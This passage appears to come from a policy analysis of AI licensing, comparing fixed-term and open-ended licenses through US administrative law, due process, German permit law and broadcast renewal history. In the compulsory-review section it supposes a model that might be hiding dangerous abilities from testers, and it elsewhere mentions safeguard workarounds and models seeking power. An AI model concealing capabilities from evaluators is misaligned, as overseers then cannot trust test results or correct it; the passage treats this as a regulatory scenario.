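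Weyl and Zhang propose a "depreciating license" to ease the trade-off in spectrum licensing. In Ofcom's description, the holder names a price at which it would sell the license and pays fees based on a percentage of that price. The holder pays more to keep the license if it names a high price, and risks a rival buying it cheaply if it names a low one. This would help little with AI, because a developer would price its license according to how profitable its model is, and a dangerous model may be very profitable.

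The investment argument also depends on how quickly a license holder recovers its investment. In 2017 the economists Milgrom and Weyl described a three-year license that the US Federal Communications Commission was then proposing for some frequencies, as a way to allow fairly quick turnover. Three years is short for a radio network but longer than most AI models stay on sale. If a model sells for twelve months before its successor replaces it, the developer would never need to renew a two-year license, so the regulator could not hold it up at renewal. A six-month license would create that risk because it would expire while the model was still on sale.

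An open-ended license for a model gives the developer little extra protection, because the developer would soon need permission to release its next model, and a regulator that wanted concessions could ask for them then. Developers that frequently release new models would gain more from clear, stable licensing criteria than from any change in license length.

Data centers are different because they take years to pay for themselves. If a government licensed the facility or the whole company and refused to renew the license after two years, the owner could be left with very expensive buildings and chips that it could no longer use. The loss would depend on what else the owner could do with them. A company that lost its own license might rent its data center to a licensed rival, and that option would give officials much less leverage over it. It would not have that option if the license were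 tied to the building. The investment argument is therefore strongest for licenses that cover facilities or whole companies and weakest for those that cover models. A long fixed term, such as the ten years in Jayapal's charter plan, would probably address most of it.

### Supervision on any day of the year

The supervision argument for open-ended licenses is that a regulator keeps a product safer by watching it all the time than by re-examining it on a fixed date. Suppose researchers find a new way to get around a model's safeguards in March, and the developer's license runs until the following January. A regulator that relied on renewal might wait ten months to act, while one that relied on continuing duties could send inspectors or tighten the license conditions that week.

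Renewals also take up staff time. Suppose a regulator oversees 20 licenses, each lasting two years, and must decide ten renewals a year. Each application might run to thousands of pages of test results, which the developer has had months to prepare and present in the best light. If five applications came due in the same month, officials who could have been inspecting developers would be reading paperwork. Developers would also have a reason to put their best safety work into the months before the deadline. A regulator with no renewals to process could send its staff wherever the risk seemed highest, even if that meant spending most of a year on a single company.

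A regulator can change a license while it is in force. In *Aligning licence terms in the 3.4-3.8 GHz band* (2022), Ofcom altered UK Broadband's notice periods and fees to match those of its competitors, less than five months after first consulting on the change. The company's owner agreed, so Ofcom could skip some of the usual procedure, but Ofcom still had to show that the change was objectively justifiable. A rival operator, VMO2, objected to what it called a "selective rewriting of history" and said that it would find it harder to rely on the terms of its own licenses. The power to amend a license at any time brings back some of the uncertainty that investors wanted an open-ended license to remove.

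A fixed-term license can carry the same daily duties, though. Ofcom's 15-year licenses include all the non-technical conditions normally found in mobile operators' existing licenses, except for the area covered and the term. The supervision argument is therefore about how a regulator with limited staff should spend its time, which depends partly on how often licenses come up for renewal. A review every ten years takes far less of an inspector's time than one every year.

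Continuous supervision is expensive too. Ofcom warned that checking whether companies meet their license obligations can take a lot of staff and money, and that companies may know more than the regulator about what those obligations cost. A poorly funded AI regulator might do few inspections under either type of license, but a renewal date would at least force it to look at each developer occasionally.

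### Secret discretion over releases

Every renewal gives an official another chance to misuse power. American broadcasters, for example, have faced political pressure over their station licenses. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described how this could happen with AI in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider release. In August, the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it. The think tank argued that these steps, along with export controls on two Anthropic models, amounted to a licensing system that Congress had never authorized.

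The Center for American Progress objected above all to the secrecy. With no public rules, it argued, a president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election but deny it to the Democratic National Committee. He could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested, or secretly require changes to a model's answers before allowing its release.

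The article doesn't discuss how long a license should last, but its reasoning supports fewer renewals. A developer refused permission to release a new model would lose future sales. A developer refused a renewal for a model with millions of users would also lose existing income and many of its customers, so an official could demand more in return for approval. A developer that needed a renewal every year might start to avoid offending the government long before anyone made a threat.

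An open-ended license with broad revocation powers would be just as easy to abuse as a fixed-term one. If a law let officials revoke a license whenever they thought it in the "public interest," they could threaten a developer at any time, not only at renewal. None of the conduct that the Center for American Progress described depended on a license expiring. The remedies it proposes, which are disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional power to overrule the president, would suit either kind of license. The Center also accepts that the president may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily.

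An open-ended license gives better protection against abuse only if the grounds for revoking it are narrow and the government has to give its reasons. Ofcom must give a holder its reasons for a proposed revocation and at least 30 days to respond. In the UK Broadband case, it published a detailed answer to each of Three's objections. An AI law could require the same for ordinary revocations, and a hearing soon after revocation when the danger is too urgent to wait.

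### Compulsory review without an end date

A regulator may never get around to reviewing an open-ended license. In 2000 the UK government auctioned a band of frequencies for 3G networks under 20-year licenses, and in 2011 Ofcom made the licenses indefinite at the government's direction. The operators never used part of that band. According to Ofcom's *Enabling future use of the unpaired 2100 MHz (1899.9–1920 MHz) spectrum* (2023), the regulator raised the problem in 2021, after a consultation on fees, but began the process of revoking the licenses only in December 2023. The revocations will take effect on April 3, 2029, although the original licenses would have ended in the early 2020s.

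Compulsory review is meant to prevent this kind of neglect, and European regulators use it for nuclear reactors. For AI, the developer might have to submit an updated safety case every year, covering new test results, incidents and changes in how people use the model. The regulator would then publish its findings. If Ofcom had had to review the unused frequencies every five years, it would have been forced to consider them in 2016 and to explain any decision to wait.

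An open-ended license with compulsory review gives investors much of what they want, because permission does not lapse during the regulator's review. It also spares users the accidental lapses that expiry can cause. Because the review comes on a known date, the regulator can call a developer in without implying wrongdoing, which is also an advantage of fixed terms.

The obvious objection is that everyone can ignore a review that has no consequences. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) identified this weakness in a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026. The plan would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concluded that the requirement would have force only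 if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

OpenAI's plan also includes annual audits by outside firms. Khan points out that these would test whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. By contrast, a system Anthropic proposed in June would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests.

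Supporters of compulsory review can reply that the regulator should be able to attach orders to its findings. The law could require the regulator to end each review with a written decision to leave the license alone, tighten its conditions, restrict the model until the developer fixes a problem, or start revocation. If a review found that a model might be hiding dangerous abilities from testers, the regulator could give the developer 60 days to run specified tests and forbid it to take on new customers in the meantime. Existing users would keep their service, and the developer would have a strong reason to finish the tests quickly.

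Orders work only if the regulator is willing to issue them. It may hesitate to shut down a popular product, especially if the government might have to compensate the developer, as Germany compensated power companies over its nuclear phase-out. The law could let outsiders go to court over a late review, or require the regulator to report overdue reviews to the legislature. Either would put some pressure on a slow regulator, but the model would stay in service in the meantime.

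Legislators could go further and suspend a license automatically if the developer failed to submit its safety case on time. The license would still be open-ended with compulsory review, since a developer that submitted on time would keep it. But if the law also suspended the license whenever the regulator failed to approve the safety case by a set date, the license would in effect be fixed-term. A fixed-term license can likewise work like an open-ended one if renewal is guaranteed. When mobile companies asked for a right to extend their 15-year licenses, or for automatic renewal, Ofcom refused because the result would be "similar in effect to awarding an indefinite licence" or a longer one.

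## Who must prove what at renewal and at revocation

American law broadly supports the claim that an end date puts the burden of proof on the developer. But Congress can put the burden on a license holder without setting an end date, and a fixed-term license can still leave the regulator with much of the burden at renewal.

### Evidence, ties and inaction

A party with the burden of production must offer evidence or lose. The burden of proof, which American lawyers also call the burden of persuasion, determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the developer files nothing or the regulator never decides, the legal default determines the result.

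Suppose a regulator suspects that a licensed model can help people write malware. The burden of production determines who has to run tests and submit the results. If two competent laboratories test the model and disagree, the burden of proof determines which side wins. If the regulator's staff never review the case, the default determines whether the model stays in service.

The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is evenly balanced, as the Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) illustrates. Under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, people claiming benefits for black lung disease or harbor injuries won such ties. The Court held that this rule conflicted with the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, so claimants had to lose them instead. When one claimant,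 a widow, had her case sent back, a judge found the evidence balanced at best and she lost, according to a blog post by the insurer AmEquity. Ties may be fairly common in AI licensing, since tests for dangerous capabilities are new and experts often disagree about the results.

### The general American rule

Section 556(d) of the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* says that "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" unless a statute provides otherwise. The proponent is whoever wants the agency to act, so a developer has the burden when it applies for a license or a renewal, and a regulator has it when it tries to revoke one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Burden of proof* similarly places the burden in its own hearings on "the applicant or the proponent of an order."

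So an end date moves the burden of proof to the developer, who has to ask for renewal. But this rule, in Section 556, covers only formal hearings, in which the agency takes evidence and decides on the record. If an AI statute let officials decide renewals from written applications without such a hearing, legislators would have to specify separately who bore the burden.

The regulator also can't ignore good evidence just because the applicant bears the burden of proof. The appeals court opinion in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Leventhal, 1976) quotes a Senate committee's explanation that, under the APA, no agency may "stand mute and arbitrarily disbelieve credible evidence." If a developer submitted sound test results at renewal, the regulator couldn't refuse renewal for lack of evidence unless it had contrary evidence or found a specific flaw in the tests.

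Sapper (2021), in *All the Tenacity of Original Sin*, argues that only a statute can change the burden of proof, because the APA makes an exception only for statutes. Sapper, a practicing lawyer, complains that agencies and courts keep treating regulations as sufficient. In one case, a regulation excused owners of empty underground tanks from leak detection. The appeals board of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made an owner prove that his tank was empty, and held it irrelevant that the agency had no evidence that it wasn't. An AI law that left licensing details to regulations, as the FRONTIER Act does for its assessors, would invite the same dispute unless the statute itself assigned the burden of proof.

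### Notice, and licenses that outlast their end dates

The APA has a separate provision on licenses, 5 U.S.C. § 558(c). Before an agency starts proceedings to revoke or suspend a license, it must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify the action. It must also give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law, or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the holder acted willfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. A regulator would probably invoke the safety exception for a dangerous model, so the chance to start complying would mostly help developers with less serious violations, such as late reports.

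Section 558(c) does not mention notice before a refusal to renew, but agencies can add it. ATF, the federal bureau that licenses explosives dealers, has a rule titled *Opportunity for compliance*, under which officials must normally give reasons and a chance to comply before refusing a renewal or revoking a license. The holder has 15 days to respond. If an AI regulator adopted the same rule, much of the procedural difference between refusal and revocation would disappear.

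The last sentence of section 558(c) sets the general American rule of administrative continuation. A license for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency decides on renewal, provided that the holder's application was "timely and sufficient." If a developer applied on time to renew a license due to end in January 2029, and the regulator didn't decide until March 2030, the license would last until then. Some reactor licenses have outlasted their stated terms in this way. Serving a model to customers seems clearly to be a continuing activity, but a single training run may not be.

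Legislators could easily overlook this rule. Under section 559, a later statute changes the APA's licensing provisions only if it does so expressly. A bill that merely set a two-year term for AI licenses would therefore leave continuation in place. Congress would have to state expressly that a license lapses while an application is pending, and doing so would punish developers for the regulator's delays.

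Together, sections 556(d) and 558(c) give the following starting positions for a formal licensing hearing, before any AI statute changes them.

| Decision | Who must produce evidence | Who loses if the evidence is balanced | Who loses if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grant | Developer | Developer | Developer, which has no permission to start |
| Revocation | Regulator | Regulator, because the license continues | Regulator, because the license continues |
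| Renewal without a presumption | Developer | Developer | Developer if it never applied; regulator if the developer applied on time |
| Renewal with a presumption | Regulator first, then developer | Developer, unless the statute moves the burden of proof as well | Developer if it never applied; regulator if the developer applied on time |

Under a presumption of renewal, the regulator or another objector must produce evidence against the holder before the holder has to defend itself. The presumption would not normally change who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. AmEquity describes the presumptions in the harbor workers' compensation law this way, and Sapper suggests a similar reading of *Metropolitan Stevedore v. Rambo*, a 1997 Supreme Court case on the same law. A legislature can write a stronger presumption that also shifts the burden of proof, and renewal would then closely resemble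 revocation.

*Rambo* also supports the table's entry for revocation. The employer in that case had to prove that circumstances justified changing an injured worker's existing award, because it was the one asking for the change.

### The same facts in a broadcasting case

The Communications Act of 1934, under which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio and television stations, contains both burdens. Section 309(e) requires a hearing on an application if there is a substantial question of fact or if the FCC cannot find that a grant would serve the public interest. The federal regulation *Nature of the hearing proceeding; burden of proof* then places the burdens of production and proof on the applicant, unless the order that sets up the hearing provides otherwise. Broadcast renewals now have their own statutory standard.

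Section 312(d), in the U.S. Code's *Administrative sanctions*, places both burdens on the Commission at a revocation hearing, even though the case opens with an order requiring the holder to "show cause" why it should keep its license. The holder gets at least 30 days' notice, though the period can be shorter where safety of life or property is involved.

The FCC can revoke a license because of conditions that would have justified refusing the original application. Suppose it suspects that a station's owner is secretly acting for somebody else. The applicant has to dispel that suspicion if it arises while the application is pending, but the FCC has to prove it if it arises a year after the grant. The facts and the legal ground could be identical, yet on balanced evidence the application would be denied and an existing license would stay in force.

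The Commission also bears both burdens in most hearings on changes to an existing license, under section 316(b) of the U.S. Code (2019). Supporters of open-ended AI licenses expect a regulator to tighten conditions as it learns more about a model. If an AI law copied the Communications Act, the regulator would have to prove its case for each contested change, including changes that followed a compulsory periodic review.

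A separate reason to put a burden on one side is that it holds the information. In a 1990 brief, the Justice Department described a case in which the FCC had given an applicant both burdens because the applicant had "peculiar knowledge" of the facts. The dispute was about how much the applicant had built before it applied for a permit.

The FCC has also split the burdens between the parties. *D. H. Overmyer Communications Co., Inc., et al* (1971) concerned whether a company had honestly reported what it spent on permits to build television stations. The company had the records, so the FCC made it produce them and support its figures. But because the charges were serious, the FCC decided that fairness required moving the burden of proof to its own Broadcast Bureau. It did so even though it rejected the company's argument that the case was really a revocation.

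The same split could suit AI. A developer has the model, the usage logs and its own test results, so it makes sense to require evidence from the developer even in a revocation case. Legislators could still let the developer keep its license when the evidence is evenly balanced. This would protect the developer's investment without making the regulator guess at what only the developer knows.

### Pesticides: the burden without the end date

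Congress has also done the opposite and kept the burden of proof on the holder throughout the life of a license. Before 1964, a pesticide maker could insist on registering a product that officials believed was dangerous, and the product stayed on sale until the government proved that it broke the law. Congress abolished this arrangement. Representative Leonor Sullivan, who supported the change, argued that a product could do great damage while the government was still collecting the data it needed to remove it.

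In the 1976 case that Leventhal decided with two colleagues, the EPA had suspended registrations of the insecticides heptachlor and chlordane. Their manufacturer, Velsicol, argued that the agency should have to justify the suspension. The court held that Velsicol had to prove the insecticides safe. It reasoned that people faced the same risk whether a product was up for its first registration or already registered, and that Velsicol had, or should have had, the relevant information.

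Registrations then ran for five years, and Leventhal adopted an argument from John Paul Stevens, later a Supreme Court justice. If five years of presumably proper use did not relieve a manufacturer of the burden of proof at re-registration, there was even less reason to relieve it halfway through the term, when the agency had just discovered a new risk. The Supreme Court rejected the opinion's general reading of the APA in *Greenwich Collieries*. But Leventhal had also relied on the pesticide statute itself, and the APA lets other statutes set a different rule.

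The EPA still divides the burdens. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Order of proceeding and burden of proof*, whoever wants to cancel a registration must first present a case for doing so. Whoever wants the registration to continue then bears "the ultimate burden of persuasion" under the same rule.

Congress could put the same clause in an open-ended AI license, which seriously weakens the argument that developers will have to prove safety only if their licenses expire. An end date would still help, because officials might not open a case even when the law favors them. Leventhal recounts that a House committee criticized pesticide regulators in 1969 for failing to cancel registrations. The committee suspected that the regulators thought they needed positive evidence of a hazard, when a lack of adequate assurance of safety was enough. A renewal date would at least have brought those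 registrations up for review.

### When a developer is owed a hearing

The Constitution also bars the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Due process applies only if the developer could lose something that courts recognize as property. It mainly determines whether and when the developer gets a hearing, rather than who wins when the evidence is evenly balanced.

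In *Board of Regents v. Roth*, the case behind Mark and Scher's advice to let AI licenses lapse, the Supreme Court held that a professor needed "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to his job, not just a hope of another year. His contract defined his entitlement, and the contract had ended.

On the same day in 1972, the Court decided *Perry v. Sindermann*. Robert Sindermann had taught in Texas public colleges for ten years, the last four at one college under one-year contracts. The college had no formal tenure, but it said in its faculty guide that it wanted teachers to feel they had permanent tenure as long as their work was satisfactory. The Court held that Sindermann should have the chance to prove that this understanding was real. If he succeeded, the college would owe him a hearing, but not necessarily his job.

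An AI regulator could create the same kind of entitlement without intending to. Suppose it publishes guidance stating that developers who comply with their license conditions can expect renewal, and then renews every license over the next six years. A developer refused renewal in the seventh year could cite both the guidance and the record. The pattern of renewals alone might not be enough to establish an entitlement, but combined with official assurances it would make a respectable case. To keep the advantage that *Roth* offers, the regulator would have to avoid such assurances, even though investors will ask for them.

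*Perry* also held that a public college cannot refuse to renew a teacher's contract in retaliation for protected speech, even if the teacher has no right to renewal. Sindermann had publicly disagreed with the college's governing board, and he claimed that it dropped him for that reason. A developer that was refused a license after criticizing the government could make a similar claim, though proving the motive would be hard.

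During a license term, the developer's position is much stronger. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a child rode her bicycle into the side of a car driven by a Georgia clergyman, who drove to reach his congregations. He had no insurance, and Georgia would suspend his license unless he deposited money to cover a possible claim, regardless of fault. The Supreme Court held that the state must first give him a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that he would be liable. Citing *Bell*, Mark and Scher expect a hearing on fault before revocation, but they find it unclear how the case would apply to issues other than liability, such as the quality of a company's engineering.

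How much procedure a holder gets depends on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing. A court weighs three things:

1. how important the private interest is;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help;
3. how important the government's interest is, and what the extra safeguards would cost.

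If a frontier model's license is revoked, the developer might lose a product worth billions. But new tests can easily give misleading results, and a mistake in the developer's favor could harm many people. Whether a court would require a hearing before revocation would probably depend on how urgent the danger is. If a hearing would take two weeks and the danger was not immediate, a court would likely expect the hearing first.

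Mark and Scher mention another exception, in which the Court let a state suspend drivers' licenses without a prior hearing when the drivers refused an alcohol test. Legislators could try something similar for AI by allowing immediate suspension when a developer refuses to let the regulator test its model. It would be much easier to establish that the developer had refused than that the model was dangerous, so there would be less risk of error.

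### If a license restricts speech

All this assumes that courts would treat an AI license like a license for a reactor or a car, but they might treat it more like permission to publish. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably does not cover a model's weights, because weights instruct a machine rather than a person. But they think it probably does cover training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and text that people produce with a model.

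They therefore advise legislators to prepare for courts to treat a licensing system as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a rule that requires official permission before someone speaks. Such a system needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government must justify any refusal. That last requirement comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that a censor must prove that a film isn't protected speech.

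That would change both renewal rows of the table. The developer would still have to apply, but the regulator would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. A law that let a license lapse because the regulator had not decided in time would also be hard to defend, because the government could then silence someone by delaying. Mark and Scher want licenses to lapse, but they also want the government to have to justify a denial. If a law did both, an end date would spare the government some procedure but would not make the developer prove its model safe.

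There are several ways around this problem. One is that the safeguards do not apply to rules that regulate the time, place and manner of speech regardless of its content. Mark and Scher think safety tests could qualify because they target dangerous conduct, such as a model seeking power, rather than opinions. Courts have upheld restrictions on software for similar reasons, including a requirement that sellers of automated trading advice register with a federal regulator. But testers judge language models largely by reading the text the models produce, and a rule against instructions for biological weapons depends on what that text contains, so a court could easily decide that the rule regulates content.

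The requirement that the government justify a refusal may also be weaker for business licenses than for films. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licenses for sexually oriented businesses, three justices concluded that the city did not have to bear the burden of proof in court, because it was not judging the content of any particular work and because a business that depended on its license had a strong incentive to sue. Both reasons could apply to a frontier developer. But three other justices would have kept the full *Freedman* safeguards, so the question remains open.

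Even if the government bore the burden of proof, it might not have to show that a disaster was imminent. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills. The government did not have to show that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more receptive to fears about biological weapons than to the more abstract fear that people could lose control of AI.

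### An illustration: OpenAI's Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). No licensing law applied to the model.

Leaving aside the speech question, suppose a statute had barred any model at the Critical level and the only evidence was OpenAI's statement.

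- If OpenAI were applying for its first license, it would have to show that Astra was below Critical. It had just said that it couldn't be sure, so it would probably lose.
- If Astra already had a license and the regulator wanted to revoke it, the regulator would have to show that Astra was at Critical. "Cannot rule out" is compatible with a chance of 5% or of 60%, so the regulator would lose.
- If the license were up for renewal with no presumption, OpenAI would lose for the same reason as on a first application.
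- If there were a presumption of renewal, the regulator would have to produce some evidence, and OpenAI's own statement would probably do. OpenAI would then lose, unless the statute had moved the burden of proof to the regulator, in which case it would win.

The wording of the ban matters as much as who bears the burden of proof. If the statute barred any model whose developer could not rule out the Critical level, the regulator could win the revocation case with OpenAI's statement alone. Legislators who wanted a cautious system could therefore keep open-ended licenses, leave that burden with the regulator, and make the grounds for revocation easier to prove.

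Who bears the burden of proof can stop mattering as evidence accumulates. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level on September 1, and a regulator could then have proved its case under the imaginary statute. The choice between renewal and revocation would have determined whether the model was lawful during the 25 days before that date. A sensible statute would also cover safeguards, since OpenAI later released Astra with limits on its most powerful cyber functions.

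### Withdrawing a lawful permit in Germany

Under section 49 of Germany's general law on administrative procedure, unless a special statute applies, an authority can revoke a lawfully granted permit with future effect only on listed grounds. It can do so if a law or the permit itself allows revocation, or if the holder has not fulfilled an obligation attached to the permit. It can also do so if later facts would have justified a refusal and keeping the permit in force would endanger the public interest, or if the law has changed and the holder has not yet used the permit. The last ground is the need to prevent or remove serious harm to the common good. The authority normally has one year to act after it learns of the relevant facts.

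German authorities must investigate the facts themselves, so the burden of production matters less than in an American hearing. If the facts remain unclear, the authority generally loses a revocation case, because it is the party relying on a ground for revocation. An AI regulator might also struggle to meet the requirement that the relevant facts arose after the license was granted. If testers find in 2028 that a model licensed in 2027 had been able to design a pathogen all along, the developer could argue that only people's knowledge of the model had changed. The regulator might then have to rely on serious harm as the ground for revocation.

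The largest difference from American practice is compensation. If a German authority revokes a permit because of later facts, a change in the law or serious harm to the common good, it must compensate the holder for losses from reasonably relying on the permit. It owes nothing under section 49 if the holder broke a condition, if the permit reserved the right to revoke, or if a fixed-term permit runs out, since there is then no permit to revoke. If Germany licensed a model for two years, it could therefore refuse renewal on new safety evidence without paying compensation, whereas revoking an open-ended license on the same evidence could be expensive.

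## Broadcast licenses: how renewal became the expected result

American radio and television licenses have always expired after a few years. Congress wanted the end date to keep stations answerable to the public. Station owners came to count on renewal anyway, and in 1996 Congress wrote much of that expectation into law.

### From three years to eight

The Radio Act of 1927 limited licenses to three years. According to the court opinion in *Citizens Communications Center v. Federal Communications Commission* (Wright, 1971), the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, often refused to renew them in the early years. The Communications Act of 1934 kept the three-year limit. Under its section 301 (U.S. Code, *Special Provisions Relating to Radio*, 2008), a license gives the holder the use of a channel "but not the ownership thereof," and no right beyond the license period.

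Congress raised the maximum license term to five years for television and seven for radio in 1981, and to eight years for both in 1996, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*. A television station now faces three renewals every 24 years, down from eight under the original three-year limit.

The FCC could have chosen a term shorter than eight years. It explained in *Broadcast License Terms* (1997) that it took the maximum because Congress seemed to want it and fewer renewals would mean less paperwork for everyone. Broadcasters added that stations would have longer to prove that a new format worked. Two public-interest groups objected that viewers would get fewer chances to hold stations to account, but the FCC replied that anyone could still complain at any time. It kept one-year licenses for experimental stations because of their "tentative nature and limited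 purpose."

Administrative continuation lets a station stay on the air for as long as the FCC takes to decide on its renewal. The license for KRON-TV in San Francisco expired on December 1, 1968. After a hearing, the FCC renewed it in May 1973 (*Committee for Open Media v. Federal Communications Commission*). By then the station had operated for more than four years past the expiration date, and the renewed license had less than 19 months to run.

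### Applying for someone else's frequency

Until 1996, a rival could apply for a station's frequency when the license came up for renewal, and the FCC had to choose between the two. In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), the Supreme Court required a single hearing for such competing applications. The FCC had granted one application and promised the other applicant a later hearing that the Court considered worthless.

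In 1965 the FCC published criteria for choosing among new applicants. It wanted the best practical service and many different owners in the mass media. It would compare the applicants' other media holdings, planned programs, past records, character, and how much the owners would take part in running the station. Under these criteria, local residents who owned no other media and planned to manage the station full time would have had a good chance of taking the license from a newspaper company that ran an average television station. But the FCC left open whether the criteria applied when one applicant already held the license.

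Older decisions strongly favored the license holder. In a 1951 case about a Baltimore station owned by Hearst, the FCC let an ordinary programming record outweigh the holder's disadvantages, partly because the challenger might not keep its promises. The FCC described this decision as a reward for "meritorious" service, but if an ordinary record counts as meritorious, nearly every station deserves renewal. In 1963 the FCC held that a challenger had to show that its service would be superior. Wright concluded that these rulings gave holders "a virtually insuperable advantage."

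### Viewers against WLBT

Viewers also gained the right to object to a renewal, but only after a court forced the FCC to hear them. In 1964 the United Church of Christ and Black residents of Jackson, Mississippi, asked the FCC not to renew the license of WLBT, a local television station. They accused the station of ignoring Black viewers, who made up about 45% of the population in its main service area, and of slanting its coverage of civil rights. The FCC ruled that the petitioners had no right to take part because they had suffered no economic loss or signal interference, and it renewed the license for one year without a hearing.

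In 1966 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that responsible representatives of the audience could contest a renewal, and ordered a hearing. The FCC held the hearing and renewed the license for a full three years. In 1969 the court threw out that decision too. The hearing examiner had treated the church and the residents as plaintiffs who had to prove their case, although the station had the burden of showing that renewal would serve the public. Because the court did not trust the FCC with a third attempt, it canceled the license itself and told the FCC to invite new applicants.

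The law always put the burden of proof on the license holder, but FCC officials in effect shifted it to objectors. The same could happen under an AI statute if the regulator's staff assumed that a license should normally continue.

### WHDH and the policy of 1970

In January 1969 the FCC took a license from its holder in a comparative renewal case for the first time. The station was WHDH-TV in Boston, which belonged to the *Herald Traveler* newspaper. The FCC found that the station's programs had been average and earned it no preference. A challenger was better on two other criteria, diversity of media ownership and the owners' involvement in management. WHDH-TV went off the air in March 1972. A few months later its owner sold the newspaper, which had depended on the station's profits.

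WHDH was an unusual case, because the FCC had reopened the original grant over private lobbying of its chairman and had later given the station only a four-month license. It still alarmed other broadcasters. Senator John Pastore introduced a bill that would let the FCC consider rivals only after refusing to renew the existing license. More than 100 representatives and 23 senators publicly supported it. Citizens' groups testified that the bill would shut minorities out of station ownership in most large cities, and its progress slowed.

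The FCC (1970) then issued a policy statement that did much the same thing. A holder would win if it showed that it had given its area "substantial" service without serious deficiencies, and the examiner could then stop the hearing without considering the rival's plans. "Substantial" meant solid service, more than the minimum that would earn renewal if nobody else applied. The FCC wanted to protect investment. It also worried that owners who might lose their licenses despite serving the public well would be tempted to do as little as possible and take quick profits.

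In the statement, the FCC also tried to stop stations from improving their service only when a review was near. It would ignore any improvements made after a rival had applied, and a station could not rely solely on good service in the last year of its three-year term. The FCC wrote that the law did not call for "a triennial flirtation" with public service. An AI regulator could similarly judge a developer's safety practices over the whole license term.

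Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented. He agreed that an outstanding record should count heavily but thought the policy took substantial rights away from the public. He called it a compromise with perhaps the most powerful lobby in Washington's history.

### Citizens and renewal expectancy

Citizens' groups and would-be broadcasters challenged the policy, and in June 1971 the D.C. Circuit struck it down. Judge Wright reasoned that the Communications Act entitled competing applicants to a full hearing, and that a challenger could never show its application was better if the FCC refused to look at it. The policy had also discouraged challengers, and in more than a year nobody had filed a competing application against a television renewal.

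The holder still kept an advantage. Wright wrote that "superior performance should be a plus of major significance," and that a challenger had a harder task than the holder. But he did not define superior performance. The FCC had opened an inquiry in February 1971 into whether programming standards could define "substantial service," according to the *Briefing Book on Broadcast License Renewal*, a collection from 1971 to 1974. The FCC (1971) issued a further notice that August to account for the ruling. It closed the inquiry in 1977 without adopting numerical standards, so the holder's advantage still depended on the FCC's case-by-case judgment.

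The courts gradually accepted that advantage under the name "renewal expectancy." Justice Marshall, writing for the Supreme Court in a 1978 case on newspapers that owned stations, recognized that a holder with a good record could legitimately expect renewal. That year, the D.C. Circuit set aside the FCC's renewal of the license for WESH-TV, a Florida station, because the FCC had not properly explained its decision. When the case came back in 1982, the court approved the renewal and ruled that the FCC could count renewal expectancy in the holder's favor, and give more weight to a better record, as long as it weighed that expectancy against the other criteria.

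The court accepted three reasons for this. A challenger might not keep its promises, whereas the holder had a record. Holders would invest more in good service if it improved their chances of renewal. And if the FCC compared holders and challengers as though both were new, it might reshape the industry haphazardly. The judges were still troubled that no television license holder had ever lost a comparative renewal.

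### The RKO cases

RKO General, a subsidiary of General Tire, spent more than 20 years defending its licenses. In 1965, Fidelity Television applied for the frequency of RKO's Los Angeles station, KHJ-TV. The hearing examiner thought neither applicant was "any bargain" and chose Fidelity, hoping it would do better than RKO had. The FCC overruled him and renewed RKO's license. The court upheld the renewal in *Fidelity Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* but insisted that it was not approving a return to the 1970 policy.

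But the FCC had made that renewal depend on the outcome of a separate case about RKO's station in Boston, where the company also faced challengers. In 1980 the FCC refused to renew RKO's television licenses in Boston, Los Angeles and New York, citing misconduct by General Tire and RKO's lack of candor with the agency. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the Boston refusal, because of the lack of candor, and that station closed in May 1982. Later that year Congress let RKO keep the New York station by guaranteeing a license to any such station that moved to a state without one, and RKO moved it to New Jersey.

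In 1987 an administrative law judge found RKO unfit to hold any of its remaining licenses. RKO then sold its stations under settlements that the FCC approved. Disney bought KHJ-TV in 1988 for $324 million. RKO still received most of the money, and about a third went to Fidelity, which agreed to withdraw after waiting 23 years and never ran the station.

Besides paying lawyers, a broadcaster whose renewal was challenged might pay the challenger to withdraw. The possibility of such a payment gave people a reason to challenge a license even if they had little interest in broadcasting, and the FCC restricted these payments in 1989. An AI regulator should expect similar challenges if it lets outsiders delay a valuable renewal, unless it bars them from taking money to withdraw.

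### What the FCC must find before it refuses

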